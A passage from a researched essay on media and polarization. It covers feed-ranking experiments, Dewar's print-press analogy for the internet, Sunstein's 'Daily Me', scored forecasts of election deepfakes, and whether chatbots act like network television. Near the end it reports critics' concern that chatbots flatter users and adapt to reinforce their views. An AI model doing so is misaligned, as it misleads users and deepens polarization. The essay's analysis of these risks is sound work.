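William Brady and colleagues tested the first part of this on Bluesky, a social network that lets outsiders build their own feeds. They assigned 2,000 users to different feeds for eight weeks around the 2024 election, according to Northwestern University's *'Diversifying' social feeds cuts exposure to toxic content, preserves enjoyment* (2026). A feed that ranked posts by expected engagement showed users roughly 37 percent more moral outrage and political content than a chronological feed before the election, and nearly 80 percent more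 after it. Users of the engagement-ranked feed came to see their network as more hostile to the other party, but their own posting, liking and sharing didn't change significantly.

Piccardi and colleagues found that political posts on X got more engagement than other posts, but hostile political posts got no more engagement than moderate ones. An algorithm that promotes engaging posts would then show people more political posts, both hostile and moderate, without favouring the hostile ones.

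The philosopher Dan Williams thinks this explanation blames algorithms too much. In an essay republished by Public Seminar as *Is Social Media Destroying Democracy* (2025), he argues that social media mattered mainly because it was democratizing. Editors and broadcasters used to decide which opinions reached a large audience. They kept out conspiracy theories and open bigotry, but also conservative views on immigration and crime that many voters held. Williams cites research by Laurenz Guenther, which found that on cultural issues the average European member of parliament is as far from the average voter as the average socialist member is from the average conservative one.

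On this account, social media revealed opinions more than it created them. People who held these opinions learned how many others agreed, and politicians learned that they could win votes by appealing to them. Williams adds that belief in conspiracy theories seems no more common now than in the past, though it is much easier to see. Eisenstein made a similar point about the disagreements that print exposed.

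Some of the evidence fits Williams's view better than the usual explanation. WhatsApp has no ranked feed, yet people who cut down on it saw less misinformation and less uncivil political discussion. VK showed posts in chronological order until 2016, and the hate crimes that Bursztyn and colleagues studied happened before then. Guriev and colleagues found the largest effects where governments had censored the press and gatekeepers therefore had the most to hide. Williams's view would also explain why a chronological feed made so little difference on Facebook, since users could all still post.

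Williams's account explains the re-ranking experiments less well, because they changed people's feelings without changing who could speak. He also treats social media content as a fair guide to what is popular. According to Kellogg Insight's *Can We Take the Doom Out of Scrolling*, engagement-driven algorithms amplify a group of politically extreme users who post far more toxic content than the average person. Brady's team found that users of the engagement feed underestimated how much other people disapproved of toxic posts. If social media simply revealed public opinion, its users should have judged that disapproval more accurately. Williams accepts that the two explanations can both be true, and they probably are. Open access let extreme users publish, and ranking then put their posts in front of people who had not sought them out.

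The explanations lead to different forecasts for a medium with only a few producers. If the cause was the removal of gatekeepers, a few companies that wrote everything would act as gatekeepers again. People would encounter a narrower range of opinions and less visible conflict. But they might privately keep the opinions that the companies left out, and resent the companies for leaving them out. Williams's relatively hopeful forecast for chatbots is based on this reasoning.

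If polarization depended on rewards for conflict and attention, a forecaster would learn much less from the number of producers. A single company that tailored its output to keep each user coming back could confirm opposite beliefs in two neighbours. The forecaster would need to know how the company makes money, what it trains its system to maximize and whether everyone gets the same content.

X also shows that counting producers can be misleading. Millions of people write its posts, far more than wrote for network television, but one company controls the algorithm, so control is more concentrated than it was among the three networks. In 2023 that algorithm moved some users' opinions in a single direction. Gauthier and colleagues note that such effects depend on the preferences of the platform's owner.

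## Internet forecasts based on the printing press

Forecasters faced the same choice of reference class when the internet was new. Some reasoned from the printing press and some from the newspapers and broadcasters that the internet might displace. Others built a model of how people choose whom to talk to. Enough time has passed to check their predictions.

### One-to-many and many-to-many

James Dewar (1998), in *The Information Age and the Printing Press*, worked out the print analogy in detail. RAND, the American research organization where he was a researcher, gave him four weeks for the project, and he called the result "speculation of the highest order". His argument has four steps.

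1. Networked computers are the first true many-to-many medium, because they let large numbers of people communicate with large numbers of others.
2. Only one earlier change in communications compares with this: the printing press, the first true one-to-many medium.
3. The press had broad and deep effects on Europe, and these came directly from its power to let a few people reach many.
4. Networked computers should therefore help to bring about changes that are similarly broad and deep.

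The second step depends on how Dewar defined his terms, which left the printing press as the only case in his reference class. He treated film, radio and television as later members of a series that print began, so he left their effects out of the forecast. Colleagues reminded him that anyone could buy a radio transmitter in the mid-1920s, and that citizens' band radio had let ordinary people talk to each other in the 1970s. He excluded both because a shortage of frequencies had kept them from growing. He also conceded that public speaking or writing might have been the first one-to-many medium, and admitted to hiding behind the words "recorded" and "true".

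In 2007, Dewar and Ang argued in *The cultural consequences of printing and the internet* that print was a better parallel for the internet than radio, the telephone, television or the video recorder. They pointed out that if the internet had anything like print's impact, it would matter far more than those later inventions, and good policy could be crucial. This argument is a reason to prepare for a large impact, but it doesn't make one more likely.

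The four steps also predict only the size of the changes, not their direction. Dewar quotes Eisenstein's view that print both inflamed religious bigotry and encouraged toleration, and he explicitly allows his own parallels to contradict each other. A forecaster therefore can't use the steps to predict whether the internet will make people's beliefs more alike.

### How the predictions turned out

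| Dewar's prediction | Result |
|---|---|
| Changes as dramatic as those print brought | too vague to score |
| Unintended consequences will dominate | too vague to score |
| Decades before the full effects are visible | borne out so far |
| About 50% of US households with a computer in 2010 | wrong, too low |
| 30% of US households online in 2010 | wrong, too low |
| Use skewed towards White, Asian, richer and graduate households | borne out |
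| Copyright "will not work" on networked computers | wrong |

The first prediction has no measure and no deadline. Dewar didn't explain how to count or weigh the unintended consequences in the second, so it is hard to imagine an outcome that would have proved him wrong. His examples are good ones, though. Erasmus set out to correct the text of the Bible, and his work led towards the Reformation. Copernicus wanted to help reform the calendar, and his work led towards a sun-centred model of the universe. The engineers behind ARPANET, the internet's forerunner, wanted to share computing power, but by its second year people were using it mainly for email. Dewar also warned that unintended consequences could upset forecasts based on historical parallels, as his own were.

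The third prediction fits the evidence, since researchers still disagree, 28 years later, about whether social media polarized Americans. But it was easy to get right, because if the internet had changed little by now, Dewar could have said that the important effects were still to come.

His figures for American households are much easier to check. *Computer and Internet Use in the United States* (File, 2013) gives the Census Bureau's survey results.

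| Share of US households | Dewar's starting figure | His forecast for 2010 | Census, 1997 | Census, 2000 | Census, 2010 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| With a computer | 28% | about 50% | 36.6% | 51.0% | 76.7% |
| Online at home | 11% | 30% | 18.0% | 41.5% | 71.1% |

By 2000, two years after Dewar published his forecasts for 2010, households had passed both of them. Part of the error came from his starting figures, which were already out of date. He called his projections deliberately conservative, and they were correct as minimums. He had noticed that extrapolating the internet's growth would give worldwide saturation before 2010. He sensibly distrusted that result but overcorrected for the United States.

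He was right about who would be online. In 2010, 82.6 percent of Asian and 74.9 percent of non-Hispanic White households used the internet at home, compared with 59.1 percent of Hispanic and 58.1 percent of Black households. The gap by education was wider, with home use at 89.2 percent in households headed by a college graduate and 35.5 percent in those headed by someone who hadn't finished high school.

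Dewar took all of these numbers from trends in computing and from surveys of who owned computers in the 1990s, not from the history of print. The part of his forecast that is easiest to check is therefore weak evidence about whether the printing press was a good analogy.

Dewar's copyright prediction drew on print. He traced intellectual property rights to the press's power of one-to-many communication, and thought that many-to-many networks would undermine them. Unauthorized copying spread online, but in 2001 an American court ordered the file-sharing service Napster to stop its users exchanging copyrighted songs. Licensed streaming services later built large businesses on copyrighted music.

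One of Dewar's best guesses isn't in the table because he declined to call it a prediction. He described a reference book that a large group of people would write together online, update constantly and link to other pages. Wikipedia launched three years later. Here too he based the idea on the internet itself, where discussion groups already kept shared lists of frequently asked questions.

### Advice against regulation

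Dewar also argued that the countries that had regulated printing least had gained most from it, and that governments should therefore regulate the internet as little as possible. He wrote that Islamic empires had suppressed printing until the nineteenth century and had fallen behind. He also wrote that censorship in Catholic countries had hurt printers of scientific books, while Dutch Protestant printers had kept the Scientific Revolution alive.

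His other cases have little to do with regulation. He says movable type had limited effect in China because printers needed thousands of characters, and in Korea because scholars refused to give up Chinese characters for a new 25-letter alphabet. These cases suggest that a country could leave printing unregulated and still gain little from it.

The advice implies a forecast that lightly regulated countries would benefit most from the internet. The forecast is too vague to score because Dewar didn't specify whether the benefit would be wealth, knowledge or social peace. If he meant wealth, China counts against it, since it censored the internet heavily and still produced some of the world's largest internet companies. Others kept drawing the same lesson from print. The History of the Web's *Would the internet exist today if the printing press didn't come before it?* quotes a 2012 article by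 Vint Cerf, one of the internet's designers, who cited the decades after Gutenberg to warn that the internet's future was "far from assured".

### Global village or cyberbalkans

In *Electronic Communities*, the information technology economists Van Alstyne and Brynjolfsson (1997) asked whether the internet would create a "global village" or divide people into separate camps, which they called "cyberbalkans". They reasoned from the limits of attention instead of from a historical precedent. They estimated that reading just the pages that one search engine added each month would have taken over five years. People who can reach everyone still have to choose whom to spend time with, and they can now choose by interest instead of by distance.

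In their model, each person has some knowledge of their own and can keep up with a fixed number of contacts. The model lists how much each person can learn about each topic, from themselves and from their contacts, and measures the similarity of two people's lists as

S = (P₁ · P₂)/(‖P₁‖ ‖P₂‖)

Here P₁ and P₂ are the two lists. The formula gives 1 if the two people can learn about the same topics in the same proportions, and 0 if they have no topic in common. Van Alstyne and Brynjolfsson use Adam Smith's butcher, brewer and baker to explain the idea. In the following invented example, each tradesman has time for two contacts.

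| | Baker's contacts | Butcher's contacts | Similarity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Village only | butcher, brewer | baker, brewer | 1 |
| One contact online | another baker, brewer | another butcher, brewer | 0.2 |
| Both contacts online | two bakers | two butchers | 0 |

In the middle row, the baker has two sources on bread, none on meat and one on drink, or (2, 0, 1), and the butcher has (0, 2, 1). Multiplying the lists item by item and adding the results gives 1, and dividing that by √5 × √5 gives 0.2. Replacing one contact each removed most of what the two had in common.

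The result reverses if the baker starts in a village of bakers and uses the internet to meet a butcher and a brewer. According to Van Alstyne and Brynjolfsson, better connections therefore divide people if they prefer a narrower range of contacts than their neighbourhood offers, and integrate them if they prefer a wider one. More time for online contacts doesn't integrate people if they spend it on others who share their interest. Tastes can also change, because someone who reads more about a subject may want to read still more, and filters make that easier.

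A second index measures how little whole communities overlap. For each pair of communities, it squares the number of shared members and divides by the product of the two sizes. It then subtracts the average of these results from 1. Two clubs of ten people each would score 0.75 if they had five members in common and 1 if they had none.

Van Alstyne and Brynjolfsson didn't predict which result would occur, and wrote that "no single scenario is inevitable". To predict the result, a reader in 1997 would have had to find out what contacts people preferred and how varied their existing contacts were.

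### Sunstein's warning about the "Daily Me"

In *Democracy and the Internet* (2001), the legal scholar Cass Sunstein used the media of his own time as a baseline. He argued that newspapers, magazines and the three television networks had helped democracy by showing people stories and opinions they wouldn't have chosen, and by giving a diverse public some common experiences. He feared that people would replace these outlets with a "Daily Me", a personal selection of news that left out everything unwelcome.

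Sunstein expected this to polarize people because, in experiments, people who lean the same way usually hold a more extreme version of their original view after discussing it together. They hear many arguments for their own side and few against it, and they adjust their opinions to win the group's approval. He also expected false beliefs to spread in cascades. If Joan doesn't know whether a waste dump is dangerous, she may trust Mary's fear of it, and Carl may then trust them both, although nobody has checked.

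Critics doubted both the baseline and the forecast. Schudson, in *Shaking Hands*, replied that people also get common experiences from everyday life, and judged Sunstein's concern "not misplaced" but exaggerated. Jacobs, in *Different Media*, counted large portal sites like Yahoo among the general-interest media, and suggested that these portals could also link to alternative sources, such as a joint site run by African-American newspapers.

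It is hard to tell how confident Sunstein was. At one point he writes that the problems will follow "by a kind of iron logic of social interactions", but he concludes that they depend on people's aspirations. Powe (2003) reports in *Disease and Cure?*, a review of Sunstein's book on the subject, that Sunstein later said he had described what could happen, not what would. In an afterword to the paperback, Sunstein called the internet good for democracy on balance. Powe concluded that the book was a warning about a harm that had not yet occurred.

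Parts of the warning can still be tested. In *Ideological Segregation Online and Offline*, Gentzkow and Shapiro (2011) measured how much conservatives and liberals differed in where they got their news. The average conservative visited news sites whose audience was 60.6 percent conservative, compared with 53.1 percent for the average liberal, a gap of 7.5 points. The gap was 1.8 points for broadcast television news, 3.3 for cable and 10.4 for national newspapers. Gentzkow reports that the gap across all media would have been 4.1 points without the internet, instead of 5.1.

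Sunstein was therefore right that online news divided audiences more than the networks did, but the internet's contribution was small, and few people got their news from anything like a Daily Me. These figures mostly describe people choosing websites, before ranked feeds became a common way to find news. Sunstein also claimed that this separation would polarize the public, but Boxell and colleagues found that polarization rose faster among older Americans, who used the internet least.

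### Which method was easier to check

Dewar's household figures were the only forecasts of the three with both a number and a date, and he didn't derive them from his analogy. The forecasts he did derive from print can't be scored, except for those about copyright and how long the effects would take. Sunstein's baseline was more useful because it specified what the internet would replace, which gave later researchers something to compare the internet with. However, his hedges make it hard to tell how large an effect would have proved him right.

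Van Alstyne and Brynjolfsson's forecast was the most checkable in principle, because they defined fragmentation, gave a formula for it and stated what would make it rise or fall. Their condition also helps to interpret the results of Gentzkow and Shapiro, who found that online news was more segregated than broadcast news but less segregated than face-to-face contact, for example with neighbours. Time online could therefore increase fragmentation if it replaces network news, but reduce it if it replaces conversations with like-minded neighbours.

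This method's weakness is that a conditional forecast can be correct and still leave people not knowing what to expect. Forecasters who use an analogy address this by assuming that conditions will resemble those of the past. A forecaster could combine the two methods by using a model to decide what to measure and past media to estimate likely values.

### Why the print analogy spread

The print analogy is popular despite its vague forecasts, and Elyse Graham's explanation is that it sells. Publishers have issued *From Gutenberg to Google* and *From Gutenberg to Zuckerberg*, and the cover of the second shows a printing press emitting a wi-fi signal. Asa Briggs and Peter Burke warn in their history of the media that no clean break marks the start of the story, but their subtitle is *From Gutenberg to the Internet*. Graham sees the same incentive in Silicon Valley, where a company raises money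 more easily by promising a revolution than by describing gradual change that depends on social habits.

Titles and covers show what publishers think will sell, which is weaker evidence than sales figures. An analogy that sells can still be accurate. Dewar, at least, was writing for a research organization, not a trade publisher.

Graham's other argument, which is more damaging to the forecasts, is that people use "the printing press" to mean the machine together with the publishers, schools, churches, laws and everything else that changed around it. This lets a writer compare the internet with print without committing to any particular effect. It also makes the machine seem to have caused all those changes by itself. Dewar acknowledged that other things were changing at the same time, and his own examples show how much they mattered. China had movable type by 1045 and Korea had metal type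 in the thirteenth century, but neither country had an upheaval comparable to the one that followed Gutenberg in Europe.

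## Forecasts of deepfakes and AI misinformation in elections

Forecasts about elections have a deadline, which most of Dewar's predictions about the internet lacked. From 2018 onwards, researchers, officials and journalists tried to forecast how elections would be affected by deepfakes, which are realistic but fake videos, images or recordings made with AI. Alarmed forecasters mostly extrapolated from recent misinformation on social media, while sceptics reasoned from older fakes, such as doctored photographs, and from earlier scares about new technology. The sceptics came much closer to what happened in 2024, but they were forecasting the effect of fakes that strangers push at voters, which is a narrower question than AI's effect on public belief.

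### Social media as the precedent

A few weeks before the 2016 US election, the technologist Aviv Ovadya warned colleagues in the San Francisco Bay Area of a coming misinformation crisis he called the "Infocalypse". After the election, the uproar over Russian advertisements and fake accounts made him look prescient. By February 2018 he expected much worse, telling BuzzFeed that "we're even more screwed now" (Nieman Lab, 2018). Metro US's *The man who predicted the fake news crisis* reports his prediction that technology would soon make it "appear as if anything has happened". One use he expected was "diplomacy manipulation", or faking an event to influence relations between countries.

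The law professors Chesney and Citron (2019) started from the same precedent in *Deep Fakes*. They wrote that online networks already interacted "in toxic ways with our cognitive biases", and that deepfakes would make the problem significantly worse. This reasoning assumes that misinformation on social media had already done serious harm, which researchers still dispute, and that the harm would have been greater if fakes had been cheaper to make or more convincing.

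ChatGPT's release in late 2022 led to a second round of warnings. Axios' *How AI will turbocharge misinformation* (2023) reported that many experts saw a "near-certain rise in misinformation", and that by some estimates AI could soon produce 99 percent or more of the information online. The World Economic Forum's 2024 risk report, based on a survey of about 1,500 experts, ranked misinformation and disinformation as the most severe global risk of the next two years and linked it to AI. The 2025 report again ranked it first over a two-year horizon. Věra Jourová, then a vice-president of the European Commission, compared deepfakes of politicians to "an atomic bomb", according to Tech Policy Press' *The AI Election Panic*.

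*Don't Panic (Yet)* (Simon and Altay, 2025) cites a survey in which 86 percent of AI researchers were significantly or extremely concerned about AI helping false information to spread, and 79 percent about large-scale manipulation of public opinion. But the survey figures don't show how likely the researchers thought these outcomes were, since people can be extremely concerned about something they think unlikely. AI researchers also know more about what a model can produce than about whether voters will see it or believe it.

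### Faked photographs

In *Deepfakes and the Epistemic Apocalypse* (2023), the philosopher Joshua Habgood-Coote disputes that deepfakes are unprecedented. He describes how William Mumler sold "spirit photographs" that seemed to show ghosts. After Mumler's trial in 1869, a New York newspaper asked who could trust a photograph again. Two years later, Eugène Appert posed actors as members of the Paris Commune committing atrocities, pasted the real members' heads onto their bodies and sold the results as genuine photographs. Film-makers used toy boats to show naval battles in the Spanish-American War of 1898. In 1985, a magazine put a doctored picture of a UFO on its cover and announced the end of photography as evidence.

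Photographs remained useful as evidence even though they could be faked. Habgood-Coote argues that this is because people who trust a news photograph rely on a profession that has rules against faking and punishes those who break them. On this view, deceptive deepfakes make video somewhat less reliable, as misleading edits and false captions already do, but they don't destroy its value as evidence.

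This precedent is less reassuring about the short run. In 1884 a writer in a photographic journal said that newspapers altered all their photographs to some degree, and photojournalists took decades to establish a norm against doing so. People who post deepfakes anonymously also don't risk a professional reputation. Part of Habgood-Coote's argument is also out of date. He stressed how much skill a convincing deepfake required, but in January 2024 a New Orleans magician cloned President Biden's voice in 20 minutes for $1, according to PolitiFact's *Not the AI election*.

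### Supply and demand

Simon, Altay and Mercier (2023), in *Misinformation reloaded?*, made the main sceptical argument before the 2024 elections, which was that demand limits the consumption of misinformation more than supply does. False stories were already free and plentiful online, yet the average user saw very few. A small, very active group, mostly strong partisans or people who distrusted institutions, saw most of them. On this argument, people who can already find more false stories than they want to read won't read more because AI increases the supply.

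They also doubted that more convincing fakes would do much harm, because reliable news is much more common. Suppose 95 of every 100 news items someone reads are reliable and 5 are false. If AI helps journalists make the reader one percentage point more likely to believe each reliable item, that adds 0.95 true beliefs on average. The reader would have to become 19 points more likely to believe each false item to add as many false beliefs. Simon, Altay and Mercier estimated that the increase for false items would have to be between 20 and 100 times the increase for reliable ones.

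They replied that AI makes messages tailored to each voter cheaper to write but no cheaper to show to people. Targeted political advertising also has small effects on most people who see it.

These arguments work best for a country's average beliefs. They are weaker for the small group that consumes most of the misinformation, whose members could become more hostile or even violent without changing the average much. Nazi radio had its largest effects where antisemitism was already strong, so existing demand can make propaganda more dangerous. Supply can also matter where people have few other sources, and Simon and Altay accept that AI content could have more influence there. The 2023 article relied mostly on evidence from wealthy democracies.

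### Past panics as a reference class

Simon and Altay see the alarm about AI as part of what the psychologist Amy Orben calls the "Sisyphean cycle of technology panics". When a new technology spreads, people worry about it, politicians ask for answers and researchers begin studying it almost from scratch. Before they can reach firm conclusions, a newer technology attracts the same worries. Orben's cycle explains why alarm keeps recurring, but it doesn't show whether the alarm was justified, because research that always arrives too late can't confirm or dismiss a fear.

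"Past panics" is a poor reference class because people usually call a fear a panic only after it has proved false or exaggerated. Suppose critics raised 20 alarms about new media and half proved correct. A writer who lists all ten false alarms but remembers only two of the correct ones will conclude that 83 percent of alarms are false, when the real figure is 50 percent. Readers commenting on an article in the AI newsletter Transformer raised similar objections. One argued that Plato was wrong to fear writing but that critics of social media algorithms were essentially right. Another pointed out that people accept older technologies because they grew up with them, which doesn't show that those technologies were harmless.

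Simon and Altay's own examples illustrate the problem. They cite the fear that radio would centralize information and allow mass manipulation, and argue that society learned to manage such threats. But Adena and colleagues' results show that this fear largely came true in Nazi Germany. A fairer reference class would include every prominent warning about new media from a chosen period, whether or not it came true. It would contain the radio fears and those about retouched photographs, which led to a failed 1912 US bill against photo editing.

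### A bet on the 2018 midterms

*Researchers wager on a possible Deepfake video scandal* (2018) describes how some researchers turned the dispute into a bet. The "yes" side would win if, by the end of 2018, a deepfake about a political candidate got more than 2 million views before anyone debunked it. The stakes were Manhattan cocktails for one side and tiki drinks for the other. Unlike most forecasts about deepfakes, the bet had a numerical threshold and a deadline. It also excluded easy wins, such as BuzzFeed's fake video of Barack Obama from April 2018, because Obama wasn't a candidate and the video itself revealed that it was fake.

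The researchers don't seem to have published the result, but the "no" side probably won. InformationWeek's *AI-Built Deepfake Videos Did Not Alter the Election* found no sign that deepfakes had affected the midterms. That is a slightly different question, since a video could reach 2 million people without changing the election's outcome.

The same pattern continued for several years. Mind Matters (2019) quotes the journalist Russell Brandom, who pointed out that propagandists targeting the French elections and the Mueller investigation had mostly relied on ordinary lies, even though deepfake tools were available. In 2020 Keir Giles, a specialist on Russia, called deepfakes the "dog that never barked". Chesney, Citron and Farid replied in *All's Clear for Deepfakes* (2020) that they "profoundly disagree".

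These early results gave the sceptics only limited support. An article in the AI Incident Database argues that deepfakes weren't yet realistic or accessible enough for political disinformation in the US elections of 2018, 2020 and 2022. The sceptics claimed that even cheap, convincing fakes would make little difference, and 2024 was a much better test of that claim.

### What reviewers counted in 2024

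Kapoor and Narayanan (2024), in *We Looked at 78 Election Deepfakes*, examined every case in a database that *WIRED* compiled from elections around the world. They found no intent to deceive in 39 of the 78 cases. For example, a Californian candidate with laryngitis openly used a clone of his own voice to talk to voters. Four of the other 39 cases were financial scams, which leaves 35 cases of political deception.

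Kapoor and Narayanan estimated that, for each deceptive case, someone without AI could have made similar content for no more than a few hundred dollars. For example, someone in India made the opposition leader Rahul Gandhi appear to predict his opponent's victory by cutting out the word "not". But this estimate covers one fake at a time, and AI saves the most money for someone who wants thousands of different fakes. Kapoor and Narayanan would reply that those fakes still have to reach people.

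Simon and Altay collected counts from several countries and platforms.

| Where | What reviewers examined | Share involving AI |
|---|---|---|
| India | 1,858 viral WhatsApp messages | about 1% |
| Bangladesh | content that fact-checkers reviewed | 1.9% |
| United States | examples of election misinformation | about 6% |
| Meta's platforms, worldwide | misinformation that fact-checkers identified | under 1% |
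| Logically Facts, a fact-checking group | its own 1,695 fact-checks | 1.35% |

The Alan Turing Institute found 16 viral cases of AI fakes or disinformation in the British general election and 11 in the French and European elections combined. It found no evidence that these cases meaningfully affected the results.

The most worrying case was in Slovakia, where a fake recording in which the pro-European candidate seemed to discuss electoral fraud went viral two days before the 2023 election. The pro-Russian candidate won. Nadal and Jančárik (2024) argue in *Beyond the deepfake hype* that distrust of institutions and existing sympathy for Russia explain both his victory and the recording's popularity. The recording is therefore unlikely to be the only reason he won, but nobody knows how many votes it changed.

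The sceptics may also have been right partly for the wrong reasons. *Generative Propaganda* (2025), which covers Taiwan and India, disputes the idea that quality, cost and distribution were the main limits on deepfakes. The study found that influencers and political consultants often made their use of AI obvious, or used it to promote someone, to avoid legal trouble and damage to their reputations. If these risks were the main restraint, harmful fakes could become more common wherever people can post them anonymously or politicians no longer face consequences for them.

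### What the counts could miss

Reviewers can count only the fakes that someone has noticed. Suppose fact-checkers examine 100 false items and identify one as AI-generated. If they catch half of all ordinary fakes but only 5 percent of AI fakes, there were 20 AI fakes and 198 ordinary ones in total, so AI's share was about 9 percent. For AI to account for half of all fakes, fact-checkers would have to be 99 times as likely to catch an ordinary fake as an AI fake. Poor detection could therefore make the published shares much too low, but it is unlikely to conceal a share as large as half.

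News databases also favour famous politicians. Brookings' *When it comes to understanding AI’s impact on elections* describes an archive that collects material directly from campaigns, partly to cover local races where AI might matter more. Even a complete archive would miss some of AI's influence. Carnegie Endowment (2025) points out that people are adding AI to already complex processes, so it can be hard to trace a change in the results back to AI.

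Simon and Altay argue that if AI had swayed large numbers of voters, the effect would probably have appeared in polls or turnout. They conclude that the evidence rules out strong effects but not subtle ones. A subtle effect could still matter in a close election. Fox News shifted the vote in 2000 by less than a percentage point in the towns that had it, and DellaVigna and Kaplan needed data from thousands of towns to detect this. An effect of that size from AI in 2024 could easily have gone unnoticed.

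Counts of fakes also leave out real recordings that people wrongly dismiss. In late 2018, Gabon's government released a video of President Ali Bongo, who had been ill and out of public view for months. Some people thought it was a deepfake, and soldiers who attempted a coup a week later cited the video. MIT Technology Review's *The biggest threat of deepfakes isn’t the deepfakes themselves* (2019) uses the case to argue that doubt about real footage is the larger danger. Atlantic Council (2024) describes a viral claim during the 2024 US campaign that real photographs of Kamala Harris's crowds were fake.

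Experiments support both sides of the argument. *Political Deepfakes Are as Credible as Other Fake Media* (Barari, Lucas and Munger, 2025) found that people believed deepfakes about as often as they believed the same kind of falsehood in text or audio. But participants often mistook real videos for deepfakes when the videos showed a politician from their own party in a scandal. The experiments had 5,724 participants (WashU, *Political deepfake videos no more deceptive than other fake news, research finds*), but they date from 2020, when deepfakes were much less realistic.

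The counts are also weak evidence about affective polarization. The political scientist Daniel Schiff told PolitiFact that deepfakes had seemingly been quite effective at stirring up "partisan animus" in 2024. This is compatible with the demand-side argument, because a fake that appeals only to people who already dislike a politician may deepen that dislike without converting anyone.

### Scoring the forecasts

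| Forecast | Result |
|---|---|
| Ovadya: technology will be able to fake almost any event | largely borne out |
| Ovadya: an "infocalypse" will follow | too vague to score |
| The "yes" side in the 2018 bet | probably wrong |
| World Economic Forum: misinformation is the top two-year risk | a ranking, so hard to score |
| Jourová: deepfakes could change the course of voters' preferences | no evidence of a large effect |
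| Farid: AI misinformation will "definitely" affect the 2024 election | any effect at all would count |
| Simon, Altay and Mercier: modest effects at most | borne out for large effects in 2024 |

Hany Farid's forecast appears in *Will AI-Generated Misinformation Impact the Results of the 2024 Presidential Election?* (Farid and McIsaac, 2024). He added that nobody knew how significant the effect would be, so a single changed vote would have proved him right. The sceptics' word "modest" is also imprecise, but their forecast at least excluded the disaster that others were predicting.

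Kapoor and Narayanan had predicted before 2024 that AI wouldn't cause a misinformation apocalypse, and Simon and Altay had also been sceptical, so both pairs were partly assessing their own earlier views. More independent support comes from a group of experts whom Simon and Altay quote. On the group's final call at the end of the year, all the participants admitted that they had expected AI to play a bigger role.

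Simon and Altay acknowledge that the warnings may have reduced the harm. After calls using the magician's fake Biden voice told New Hampshire residents not to vote in the primary, the Federal Communications Commission fined the consultant behind them $6 million. If such responses discouraged imitators, the low counts for 2024 reflect preparation for deepfakes and may not hold if that preparation stops.

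### The 2026 midterms

The US midterms of November 2026 were a harder test of the sceptics' forecasts, because the tools had improved so much in two years. Reviewers don't yet seem to have published counts of synthetic media comparable to those for 2024, so it is too early to count the midterms as another success for the sceptics.

Discussion before the vote had already widened beyond fakes. In *How AI Is Reshaping Election Information Ahead of the 2026 US Midterms*, Hendrix (2026) interviewed Lawrence Norden of the Brennan Center for Justice in August about the center's new brief on AI and election disinformation. Hendrix noted that millions of people were using chatbots to find election information as well as to create it.

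When counts do appear, reviewers will need to know whether people saw or believed more false content in total before concluding that the alarmed forecasters were right. A rise in the share of fakes made with AI won't be enough by itself, because someone who would have used Photoshop in 2020 may now use an AI tool.

### People who choose to ask

The sceptics' success in forecasting the effects of deepfakes is weak evidence about chatbots, because the sceptics' main arguments apply to content that has to compete for attention. Simon, Altay and Mercier set chatbots' mistakes aside in 2023. Kapoor and Narayanan classified chatbots' wrong answers to voters' questions as non-deceptive because nobody intended to mislead, but they didn't consider those answers harmless.

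A deepfake has to attract the attention of indifferent voters, but someone who asks a chatbot a question is already paying attention. Most people don't look for false stories, but many want to know how to vote or what a candidate has promised, so a chatbot's wrong answer can reach people who would never have sought out misinformation.

By 2025, Simon and Altay were addressing chatbots directly, arguing that friends and colleagues also make mistakes and that people generally cope without changing their political views much. But a single chatbot could give millions of people the same wrong answer, whereas friends' mistakes tend to differ.

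They also doubted that chatbots would change the politics of people who form relationships with them, because even long-term romantic partners rarely persuade each other to change their political views. The comparison is imperfect because people tend to choose partners who already agree with them. Simon and Altay themselves cite experiments in which conversations with LLMs changed people's opinions, though the participants were paid to take part.

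They suggest that a chatbot might instead adapt to its user's views and reinforce them. In that case the demand-side argument would support a forecast of greater polarization, because people who wanted confirmation could get it on any subject without finding a source that already agreed with them.

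## Whether chatbots resemble network television or social media

In early 2026 several writers argued that chatbots would undo some of what social media had done to public opinion, because they work more like the old television networks. Matthews made the comparison, Dan Williams developed it in March, and John Burn-Murdoch of the *Financial Times* tried to test it later that month. Critics replied that chatbots are closer to social media because they flatter their users and adapt to them.

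### The case for network television

The argument depends on four premises, though no single writer sets them out together.

1. People take questions to chatbots that they would otherwise have answered from more varied sources.
2. Chatbots give everyone much the same answers.
3. Those answers are close to expert opinion or to the political centre.
4. People believe at least some of what chatbots tell them.

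If all four are true, people's beliefs should move closer together. The evidence for the first is mostly about search. Matthews cites an internal OpenAI study in which about half of ChatGPT use was for asking something rather than writing or completing a task. The Argument cites a Pew study from March 2025 in which Google users were half as likely to click on a link when an AI summary appeared. Neither figure is specific to politics, and someone who skips three websites that agree with the summary hasn't missed a different view.

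Matthews gives an example of chatbots agreeing. In January 2026, after an immigration agent shot and killed a driver, Renee Good, in Minneapolis, users of X asked Grok whether she had been trying to run the agent over. Although Grok belongs to Elon Musk's company xAI, it said she hadn't, which annoyed many conservatives. Matthews reports that Claude, GPT and Gemini gave similar answers, which he attributes to their training on very similar text. The Argument adds that only the largest companies and states can afford the computing power for a leading model. The researchers who build these models also come from a pool of a few thousand people who move between the same firms.

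Chatbots trained in similar ways don't always give the same answer. In an essay republished by Asia Times, the economics blogger Noah Smith cites an analysis of about 1.67 million fact-check requests that X users sent to Grok and another AI service, Perplexity. The two services agreed on 52.6 percent of the posts that both rated, and on 13.6 percent one called a claim true and the other called it false. People probably ask about claims that are harder to judge than most, and human fact-checkers often disagree too. Still, if the three television networks had contradicted each other this often, they would hardly have given Americans a shared picture of the news.

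Williams and Smith both expect chatbots to moderate public debate, but for different reasons. *Can AI save the integrity of our news systems?*, by Roper, quotes Williams calling chatbots "a technocratising force" that returns influence to experts. Williams argues that AI companies compete to sell expert-level intelligence, so partisan or false answers would make the product worse and could damage the companies' reputations or get them sued. Smith argues that a Democrat mostly talks about politics with other Democrats, but a chatbot has learned from text by supporters of both parties, so its answers should be closer to the country's average view.

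If 70 percent of the public supports a policy that 90 percent of specialists oppose, a chatbot would lean towards the policy on Smith's reasoning and against it on Williams's. The Argument's account of training fits Williams better, because newspapers and academic publishers make up an outsized share of the data, and developers then train their models to follow mainstream experts.

Williams expects people to listen because a chatbot can address their particular doubts without getting tired or talking down to them. But he calls his thesis "highly speculative", according to the Ukrainian news site Hvylya, and says he believes it mainly because of his own extensive use of chatbots.

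### Burn-Murdoch's simulated users

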